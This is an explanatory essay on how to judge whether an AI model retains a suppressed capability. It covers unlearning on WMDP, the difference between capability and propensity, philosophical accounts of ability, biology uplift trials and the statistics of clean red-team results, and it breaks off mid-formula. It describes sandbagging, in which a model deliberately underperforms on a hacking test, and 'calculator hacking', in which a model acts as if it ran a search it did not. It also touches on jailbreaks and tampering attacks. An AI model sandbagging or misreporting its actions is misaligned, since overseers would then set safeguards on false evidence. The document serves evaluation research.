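# What counts as evidence that an AI model can still produce a behaviour

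## The question and the terms it needs

Capability evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do. Developers and governments rely on it most for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. A good result usually shows that the model has the ability. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a model that lacks the ability can get the same score as one that has it but does not show it. A residual capability is an ability that a model still has but does not show in normal use.

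In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) took Zephyr-7B, a small language model that anyone can download, and trained it further with a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Its score on their multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, the model's score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, so the training had not broadly damaged it. Suppose a company plans to release a model treated this way, and a staff member must decide from a near-chance score whether the dangerous knowledge is gone. How strongly the score supports that conclusion depends on what "gone" means and on what else anyone has tried to draw the knowledge out.

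### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. Whatever the model has learned is therefore stored in the weights, but nobody can look up a fact there as they would in a database, which is why most of the tests described below are needed.

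A user's text, called the prompt, enters the network as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, for the next layer. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the prompt.

The network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ is usually written $P_\theta(y \mid x)$. Summing this over every answer that shows some behaviour gives the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. It may be one in two or one in a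 million. A tester who reads ten answers will almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million behaviour, but can easily calculate from the elicitation probability how many answers would be enough.

After a model's first, long round of training, developers usually fine-tune it before release, which means they train it further on a much smaller dataset and so change its weights. Refusal training is fine-tuning that makes a model decline harmful requests. Li and colleagues call it the primary safeguard, but note that adversaries can get past it with specially built prompts, or "jailbreaks". This is possible because refusal training changes how readily the model answers, and may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

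### Unlearning, and what would count as gone

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or skills from a model, in the hope that even a successful jailbreak cannot elicit them. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method Li and colleagues used on Zephyr-7B, needs two collections of text. The forget set contains the data whose influence should be removed, here biology papers related to the test questions. The retain set contains the data whose influence should be kept, here Wikipedia articles.

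RMU works on activations at one layer of the network. For text from the forget set, it pushes them towards a fixed random direction and makes them unusually large, so that later layers have trouble processing them. For text from the retain set, it holds them close to what the untouched model would produce. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

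where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the squared distance between the activations and the random target, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. Only three layers change. For that reason Li and colleagues themselves allowed that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, sort unlearning methods by intention. Some aim to remove knowledge, and others accept that the model may still encode it and restrict what comes out. They file RMU under suppression.

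The test in this case was the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, its developers wrote questions about knowledge that precedes that information, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

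The evaluation software compares the values that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the letter with the highest value as the model's answer. A written refusal therefore cannot affect the score, which is an advantage in a test of knowledge, but neither can an explanation, a plan or a correct answer in the model's own words. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps that a weapon requires. The company's decision depends on the inference from a low score to missing knowledge.

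A score of 25% looks like the natural mark of absence, but a better standard exists. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean one thing only: that the treated model is approximately indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. That comparison model is the reference model. Write $D$ for all the training data, $F$ for the forget set, $\Theta'$ for the treated model and $\Theta_R$ for a model trained on $D$ without $F$. Training involves chance, so the definition compares distributions $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ over possible models (the symbol has nothing to do with the training loss above), and requires that

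$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$. The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the models' behaviour. Names for the comparison model vary. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, call it the retain model, *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) has "golden reference point", and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses the plain term reference model.

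Zephyr-7B's 31.2% shows why the difference matters. The biology part of WMDP has just under 1,300 questions, and random guessing on that many would almost never reach 31%, so something besides luck explains the score. It could be leftover hazardous knowledge. It could also be general biology knowledge, skill at spotting implausible options, or an answer key that uses one letter too often, and all three might help a model that had never read the forget set. Nobody can tell which it is without a reference model. A score that is too low is also suspicious, because blanket refusal can push a measure of forgetting towards zero while taking the model further from the retrained one, as Yoon and colleagues point out.

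Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, because it does not specify which training data to delete or compare models with one retrained without that data. This comparison is mostly impractical at the largest scale, where developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even a reference model retrained without certain data might work out some dangerous things from the general biology that remained. Matching it would therefore show that deletion succeeded but would not guarantee safety.

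### Does, would, could

People who say that a model "can" help with a weapon may mean three different things. They may mean that it does help, in that ordinary requests produce the behaviour at a noticeable rate. They may mean that it would help under some input, in that the unmodified model gives the harmful answer to at least one prompt, perhaps one that no ordinary user would type. Or they may mean that it could help after somebody altered its weights or interfered with its activations.

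If a model does something, it would do it under some input, and if it would do it under some input, it could do it after modification, since making no change counts as a modification. The reverse implications don't hold. The treated Zephyr-7B fails on the standard WMDP questions, which is evidence about what it does in that one format. This doesn't show whether an unusual prompt or a few hours of fine-tuning would bring back the right answers.

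The claim about modification also needs a limit, or it becomes trivial. With enough biology textbooks and computing power, anyone could train almost any network to answer the questions, even one that had never been trained on any biology. The claim has to specify how large a change is allowed and what the change may add from outside, or it won't be about this model in particular. Philosophers have long debated what it takes for someone to be able to do something, and their debate is relevant to where the limit should be.

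Behind all three claims lies a distinction between capability and propensity. A capability is what a model is able to do, and a propensity is a tendency to behave in some way. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference in mathematical form. In a standard model from psychological testing, the probability of success on a task is

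$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the ability of the test taker, $b$ for the difficulty of the task, $a$ for how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ for an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity behaves differently, because too much of it and too little can both spoil the result, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one and get a hill with an ideal band in the middle. One of their examples is a system with a taste for red that must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes it fail. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. In neither case does failure show that the system cannot compare two numbers.

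Refusal is a propensity in this sense, and it can hide a capability completely. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, can do the same. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a system that recognises a test for hacking skills and does badly on purpose, which could lead its developers to adopt security measures that are too weak. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separately measures what a model knows, how it holds up under adversarial questioning and how harmful its answers are when it gives them, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treats capabilities and the propensity to use them as separate things to assess, and lists ways to infer "rare or suppressed"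 capabilities with few resources among the problems that need more research.

### The asymmetry between success and failure

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance on a task. When it succeeds, it comes close to settling whether the model has the capability. Barnett and Thiergart write that if a model completes a task, this "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities". That is right for a task such as finding and exploiting a real software flaw, which hardly anyone does by accident. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, so only a score over many questions means much. The claim also assumes that the tester did not supply the answer, which is easy to rule out for a plain question but much harder once the tester has started to retrain the model.

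No number of failures proves that a model can't produce a behaviour. A clean result, meaning a test in which the behaviour never appeared, covers only the prompts that the tester tried. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, which Feng and colleagues report for the model in one such experiment, there are about $10^{90}$ strings of that length. Because outputs are sampled, a prompt that failed a hundred times may still succeed on the next try. The tester also can't try every way of altering the model. Barnett and Thiergart add that no principled method exists for telling whether a tester has drawn out the best a model can do. Under-elicitation, which means reporting less ability than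 the model has because the tester stopped too early or used weak methods, can therefore go unnoticed.

From this they conclude that failing to find a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. How strong the evidence is depends on the method used. Finding nothing with ten careless prompts is very weak evidence. Finding nothing is much stronger evidence, though still not proof, if the method has reliably exposed the ability in a positive control, a model known to have it. The practical problem is to say how much stronger, and against which attackers, because the most determined attacker may have better methods than the tester.

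### Four kinds of evidence

Che and colleagues classify tests by what the tester may alter. They distinguish attacks on the input from what they call model tampering, which changes the weights or the activations. They justify tampering by the safety engineering principle that testing should subject a critical system to stresses at least as extreme as those it will meet in use. The evidence comes in four kinds, ordered by how much the tester may change.

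1. Ordinary prompts change nothing: the tester sends the model the kind of request it would normally get and counts how often the behaviour appears.
2. Prompts found by search change the input: a program or a patient human hunts for an optimised prompt, a piece of text that triggers the behaviour where ordinary requests do not.
3. Further training changes the weights: the tester fine-tunes the model on a small dataset and watches whether the missing ability comes back.
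4. Latent search works on the model's internal states: the tester reads or alters the activations, or the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens as they enter the network), and looks for the ability there.

Ordinary prompts give evidence of what a model does. Prompts found by searching for ones that trigger a behaviour give evidence of what it would do under some input, and further training gives evidence of what it could do after modification. Evidence from internal states is harder to classify. Altering a model's activations is a kind of modification, but someone who can only type into a chat window cannot do it. A tester who reads the activations without altering them may find traces of a fact that the model never uses in any answer.

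## What it means to say that a model can do something

A claim about what a model can do after modification needs a limit on how much modification counts. People take a similar limit for granted when they talk about what a person can do. Most adults could speak Finnish after five years of lessons, but nobody means that by "she can speak Finnish".

Philosophers have long tried to say what it means to be able to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a survey of their attempts, restricts abilities to agents, so a glass can have a disposition to break when someone strikes it but no abilities. In 2024, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin gave an account for machine learning models. They think the question of agency doesn't have to be settled first, because engineers and regulators already make claims about what models can do and need some way to judge whether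 those claims are true. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) repeats the core of their account, which is that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", though most of the difficulty is in saying what "reliably" and "tried" mean.

### Queries, success conditions and background conditions

Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester needs some vases to show him (the queries) and a rule for what counts as getting one right (the success condition). The tester also has to settle the background conditions, such as how good the light is, how long he may look and whether he may pick the vase up.

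When someone tests a language model on addition, a query is a pair of numbers such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is the output 57. The tester has to turn the pair into a prompt, and can add worked examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning, which often changes the result. The wording of the prompt is therefore a background condition, and so are the software that splits text into tokens and the procedure that picks the next token from the model's probabilities.

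A poor choice of queries can undermine a test. If we test a man's ability with Ming vases using only Yuan vases, his success is evidence of that ability only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. The WMDP questions have this weakness by design, since they leave out the most dangerous knowledge.

### The orthodox analysis

Harding and Sharadin want any account of capability to treat reliable success as better evidence than a single success, to allow that a model can have an ability it fails to show, and to explain why accidental successes don't count.

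The second requirement is the distinction, from Chomsky's linguistics of the 1960s, between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which involves working out what someone with mistaken information will think. A model without chat training may be unable to answer in the required format and yet give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates competence from performance by using repeated attempts. For example, a model that solves nine of ten tasks at least once in four attempts, but none of them all four times, would have a ceiling (tasks solved at least once) of 90% and a floor (tasks solved every time) of zero. A model that solves six tasks every time and the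 other four never would be more dependable but able to do less, with a floor and a ceiling of 60%.

A natural definition follows, which Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis:

$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \text{there are background conditions } B \text{ under which } M \text{ reliably does } X.$$

They believe most machine learning practitioners already work with something like it. It explains why an evaluator who gets a poor score looks for a better prompt, and why failure under one set of conditions is only weak evidence that a model can't do something.

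The word "reliably" excludes cases like UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random from the vocabulary. UNIFORM might produce any text, including a correct proof or a working weapon design, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 100-token answer is about one in $10^{450}$. Real language models also give every text some probability above zero, unless the sampling software discards unlikely tokens. The claim that a model "would" show a behaviour under some input is therefore empty without a minimum probability.

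Requiring reliable success doesn't exclude every case it should. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. One such success doesn't make the model reliable across many pairs of numbers. But if a prompt template inserts the right sum for every pair, the model succeeds every time, so on the orthodox analysis it can add.

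Real tests have the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as answering yes when the sentences shared many words, and its scores dropped on examples designed so that these shortcuts would fail. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known dataset of causes and effects. Both models succeeded reliably on the original tests. As Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, some people credit such models with humanlike capacities while others see shallow pattern matching, and a score alone isn't enough to show which view is right.

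### What "trying" amounts to

Philosophers have a much older analysis on which someone can do X when she would do it if she tried. Harding and Sharadin add this condition to the orthodox analysis. On their account, a model can do X if there are background conditions under which its outputs reliably succeed whenever they are best explained as aimed at doing X. They call producing such an output "trying", without claiming that the model has intentions.

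By their test, an output counts as aimed at a task if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. A model that is adding should give a new answer if the tester changes 23 to 24, and the same answer if the tester replaces the plus sign with "plus". The model instructed to say 57 still says 57 when the numbers change, so its correct answer to the original sum isn't evidence that it was adding. An output can pass this test and still be wrong, in which case the model tried and failed.

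In the resulting protocol, the evaluator runs the queries under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that wasn't an attempt, and checks how often the remaining ones succeed. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to say that the model can do the task. If most outputs are discarded, the conclusion is based on few cases and deserves less trust.

The most useful consequence for safety testing is that refusals, however many, are no evidence that an ability is missing. A model that declines to answer every question fails the first half of the test, so the evaluator discards its refusals. Harding and Sharadin use the same reasoning to explain why refusal training can leave an ability intact: the model tries less often, but for most abilities its attempts succeed as often as before.

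Sandbagging is harder to catch. Suppose a model always gives the sum plus one. Its output changes with the numbers and ignores the wording, so it passes both halves of the test, and the evaluator records a genuine failure at addition. The definition itself does not lead to this mistake, because "aimed at one more than the sum" explains the outputs better than "aimed at the sum", but the evaluator has to think of that explanation first. Less regular underperformance would be even harder to recognise from outputs. Harding and Sharadin admit other limits. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so evaluators have no irrelevant details to vary. They also accept that behaviour alone may not identify the best explanation and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

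A further objection comes from the debate about human ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Keith Lehrer's case of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, which look to him like drops of blood. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose it, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. A model whose refusal training worked perfectly would be in the same position. No prompt would produce an attempt, yet it might still be true that any attempt would succeed. Harding and Sharadin concede that most people would say such a model had lost the ability.

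Harding and Sharadin point to a revised account of human ability that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017. For an agent to be able to do X, some action must be practically available to her such that she would do X if she tried to do that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the proposal never explains what makes an action available. For language models, Harding and Sharadin can at least partly answer this by measuring an action's availability as the probability the model assigns to the texts that would count as doing it. This measure is close to the elicitation probability, and it again leaves open how low the probability can be before the action stops being available.

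### The best case or the average

Other researchers reject the idea that one good set of conditions is enough. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a test score is always an inference, and that evaluators should state the theory behind it. In the simplest of their models, the score on question $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i,$$

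where $\theta_i$ is the underlying ability, $s(x_i)$ is the shift that comes from the particular wording $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. They assume that the shifts average out to zero over the natural ways of wording the question. Capability is then what remains after averaging, and a benchmark that words each question only once can't separate it from the effect of the wording. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) has a similar definition, on which average performance over questions and prompts must stay significantly above a baseline and survive small rewordings.

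A model might fail a question under 999 ordinary wordings and answer it perfectly under one. Its average success rate is 0.1%, which a company buying an assistant can treat as zero. Someone worried about misuse would care most about the one wording that works, because an attacker can copy and reuse it. Jo and Wilson hold that no theory of capability is strictly better than the rest. But averaging over natural wordings is poorly suited to residual capabilities, because it gives almost no weight to the unusual inputs that might bring back a suppressed ability.

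Searching for the best conditions also makes comparisons between models fairer. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the prompt that suits it, provided its outputs are real attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a related warning from Millière and Rathkopf against "anthropocentric bias", which includes dismissing a capacity because the model doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way.

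### Planted answers and rare successes

An optimised prompt may contain the answer it is supposed to draw out. This makes no difference on the orthodox analysis, which treats any procedure for turning queries into prompts as an admissible background condition. The conditional analysis handles simple cases well, because the tester can change the question while keeping the planted answer in the prompt, and see that the output still matches the planted answer.

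Ability is harder to judge when the prompt gives partial help. If a prompt explains a method and the model applies it correctly to new questions, the outputs do follow the questions, and the conditional analysis counts this as an ability under those conditions. That seems right for a short reminder and wrong for a whole textbook, but the definition sets no limit on how much help is allowed. The test that an output must stay the same under harmless changes to the prompt can also be too strict. Automatic search often finds strings so fragile that changing a harmless word breaks them. An output that depends on such a string fails the test, even if the knowledge in it came entirely from the model.

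Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million samples. Both analyses require reliability, and the model isn't reliable by any ordinary standard. Harding and Sharadin recognize this problem and let the threshold vary, because a single occurrence of some harmful outputs may be reason for concern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds. A problem counts as impossible for the model if the probability of solving it is below a tiny $\epsilon$, and the model has a stable capability if that probability is above a much larger $\delta$. For most choices of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, the one-in-a-million answer would fall between them, where the paper leaves the question unsettled.

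Research on reasoning models mostly uses a looser standard called pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, adds abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. It counted a problem as within a model's scope if any of the $k$ samples solved it, and found that the starting models already produced correct solutions with 128 or 1,024 samples. *AuXSpec* (2026) got a different result with a model that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 samples per problem, the starting model solved 85.7% of the problems and the trained model solved 96.3%, and 33 problems were solved only by the trained model. A study's conclusion can depend on its choice of $k$. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain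 as new knowledge when the starting model finishes eight samples and gets all eight wrong, but a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two times in three.

A rare success shows more when it is less likely to have happened by luck. A correct and detailed answer of 100 tokens can't be a lucky guess in the way a correct letter on a multiple-choice test can, even if it appears only once in a million tries. Random tokens would essentially never produce it, so much of its content must have come from the model or the prompt. Whether a rare success is useful also depends on whether the user can recognise it. Someone who can test answers automatically needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-million success, and can discard the rest. The model and the checker are then reliable together, although the model alone is not. A user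 who can't tell the correct answer from a million wrong ones gains nothing from it.

### Where the model ends

Whether the checker is part of the model depends on how we define the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every possible next token. The architecture and weights determine that function. They call everything else scaffolding and treat it as part of the background conditions. This includes the tokeniser, the sampling procedure, any hidden instructions from the developer, and any filters or tools around the model. They admit that this division is largely a convention. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model, and that very elaborate scaffolding makes a new model.

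A content filter might block every harmful answer before the user sees it. In that case, Harding and Sharadin conclude, the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks a "deployment-specific" one, while the model and filter together can't produce the harm at all. Philosophers make a matching distinction for people. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability, because she has no racquet or ball. Harding and Sharadin say the filter "masks" the model's ability, much as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile. The masked ability still matters if someone can remove the filter.

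Scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use external tools, can also make a system more capable than the bare model, and can even produce help that the bare model would withhold (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026). *When Agents Fail* (2026) therefore compares complete systems of model and harness (the program that runs the model as an agent), varying one while holding the other fixed. A test of the bare model may underestimate what an agent with tools can do and overestimate what a chatbot behind a good filter can do.

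Fine-tuning changes the weights, so on Harding and Sharadin's criterion it produces a different model. They argue that fine-tuning differs from training only in degree, since it is training that starts from an existing model's weights. When a treated model fails and its fine-tuned successor succeeds, neither analysis directly establishes whether the treated model had the ability, because a different model succeeded. Harding and Sharadin allow that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the ability was already there, and they suggest using the amount of computation as a rough measure of how hard the ability is to elicit.

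If fine-tuning were just another background condition, the orthodox analysis would credit almost every network with almost every skill. Calling the fine-tuned network a new model prevents that, and the tester must then show that the skill came from the old weights and not from the new data. *The Master Key Hypothesis* draws nearly the same line. It counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction) can elicit it, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering changes the function that the network computes without changing the weights, so on a strict reading of Harding and Sharadin's criterion the steered network is a different model too.

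For a safety decision, who can change a model matters more than whether the changed version is still "the same model". A person who downloads the weights can fine-tune them however that question is answered.

### What a user can do with the model

Harding and Sharadin separate the claim that a model can do X from the claim that a user can do X with the model's help, and they leave claims about users to other work. Inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware with a model that cannot create it by itself. The reverse also happens, when a model has an ability that its users never manage to use.

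In biology, there are measurements of both what models can do alone and what people can do with them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 novices work on difficult questions and computer tasks with either language models or only the internet. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5%, while novices with models scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%.

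The gap between what a model can do and what a person can do with its help was wider in laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 with language models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers, so safety filters can't explain this result. Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Today's models are considerably stronger than those from mid-2025, so we can't infer from this result what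 novices could do now. It does show that the models' high benchmark scores hadn't meant that novices using them could complete the laboratory work.

Misuse requires a person to finish the job, and releasing a model adds risk only if it lets that person do something they otherwise couldn't. Safety decisions about misuse therefore usually depend on what users can do with the model's help. The common term for this help is uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic ran trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and that the results contributed to the stricter safety level it chose for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*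 (2026) lists the uplift ratio as 2.53 for that model and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds large uplift in information about biological weapons, but low and uncertain uplift across the full chain of practical steps. The model's own ability matters more directly when no user has to finish the work, as with an agent that breaks into computers by itself.

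A trial with users can miss an ability just as a test of a model can. Zhang and colleagues found that models scored higher working alone than novices did using them, and infer that the novices weren't getting the best out of the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared a new model, Beam, with the existing Kimi K3 as help for novices planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The result wasn't statistically significant, and one participant was an outlier. The developer concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial was too small to support that conclusion, because it could easily have missed a real benefit.

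## Evidence from ordinary prompts

A test of a model alone can be too small to provide much evidence, as the Beam trial was. With ordinary prompts, testers can at least calculate how large the test has to be.

Realistic requests are hard to invent, so OpenAI takes them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with users' conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and let the unreleased model write the next answer. A grading model checks that answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad answers is their forecast of the rate after release. They later check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

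The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed. Where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in eight of eleven categories. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

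Real conversations also give a model few signs that it is being tested, which makes sandbagging harder. GPT-5.2 was asked to identify which transcripts came from evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated deployments.

Williams and colleagues point out that even a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Most safety benchmarks are much smaller, with a few hundred prompts.

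### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a model. On one, it shows the behaviour at a worrying rate $p_1$, and on the other at a lower, acceptable rate $p_0$. If each prompt independently has a chance $p$ of producing the behaviour, then $n$ prompts in a row will all come back clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Dividing that probability under the first hypothesis by the same probability under the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

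$$\Lambda = \left[\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right]^n.$$

The updated odds on the worrying rate are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio $\Lambda$. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes the worrying rate very unlikely.

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. Suppose a model handles all of them without a failure, and the developer wants to know whether its failure rate is 0.001 or 0.0005. The probability of this result at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the lower rate, is $(0.999/0.9995)^{520} \approx 0.77$. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

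This is because, for small rates, $\ln \Lambda \approx -n(p_1 - p_0)$, where $n(p_1 - p_0)$ is the number of extra failures expected at the higher rate. Here that is 520 times 0.0005, or about a quarter of one failure, so its absence is unsurprising. The tester would need about 4,600 clean prompts to cut the odds by a factor of ten at these rates.

A clean result is much stronger evidence against more common failures. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 prompts is $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts.

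If the behaviour occurs in one in 1,000 responses, though, meeting the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, and at one in 10,000 it takes about 30,000. AdvBench would miss the behaviour about 59% of the time at the first rate and about 95% of the time at the second.

A model that fails on 1% of prompts, independently, has about a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. A model that never fails would always pass, so the likelihood ratio between the two is also 0.05. If the alternative to a 1% failure rate is 0.5%, the same 299 clean prompts give a ratio of only 0.22, which is weaker evidence against the 1% rate. A developer who claims to have halved a harm rate therefore needs a much larger test than one who claims only that the harm is not common.

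A tester who doesn't want to choose two hypotheses can report an upper bound on the failure rate $p$. If $n$ prompts produce no failures, solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for $p$ gives a 95% confidence bound of roughly $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 520 prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.57%, or one in 174. After 2,100 without a failure, the size of the largest suite in Kaur's review, the bound is one in 701. A service that answers a billion such prompts a day could stay within that bound and still produce more than a million bad answers daily.

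For residual capabilities, we compare a model that lacks the ability, with $p_0 = 0$, to one that has it but rarely shows it, with an unknown $p_1$. Refusal training can reduce $p_1$ to as little as one in 10 million without removing the ability. At that rate, 520 prompts that don't produce the behaviour give a likelihood ratio of 0.99995. This result is almost no evidence that the ability is missing, though it can be good evidence that the behaviour is uncommon.

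If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a tester should expect about five or about three failures in 520 prompts, so seeing just one favours the lower rate. But a single harmful answer is also very strong evidence that the model has the ability, provided the tester can reproduce it. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio of such a finding at $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the procedure produces it by mistake. If that happens one time in a hundred, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 100.

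### Elicitation rates and positive controls

A failure rate doesn't belong to the model alone. It also depends on the prompts, the sampling and the rule for scoring answers. Kaur therefore replaces $p_1$ and $p_0$ with two elicitation rates. The rate $q_1$ is the chance that a given procedure brings out the behaviour if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$ is the chance that it does so if the model is acceptable. After $n$ independent runs without success, the likelihood ratio is

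$$\Lambda = \left[\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right]^n.$$

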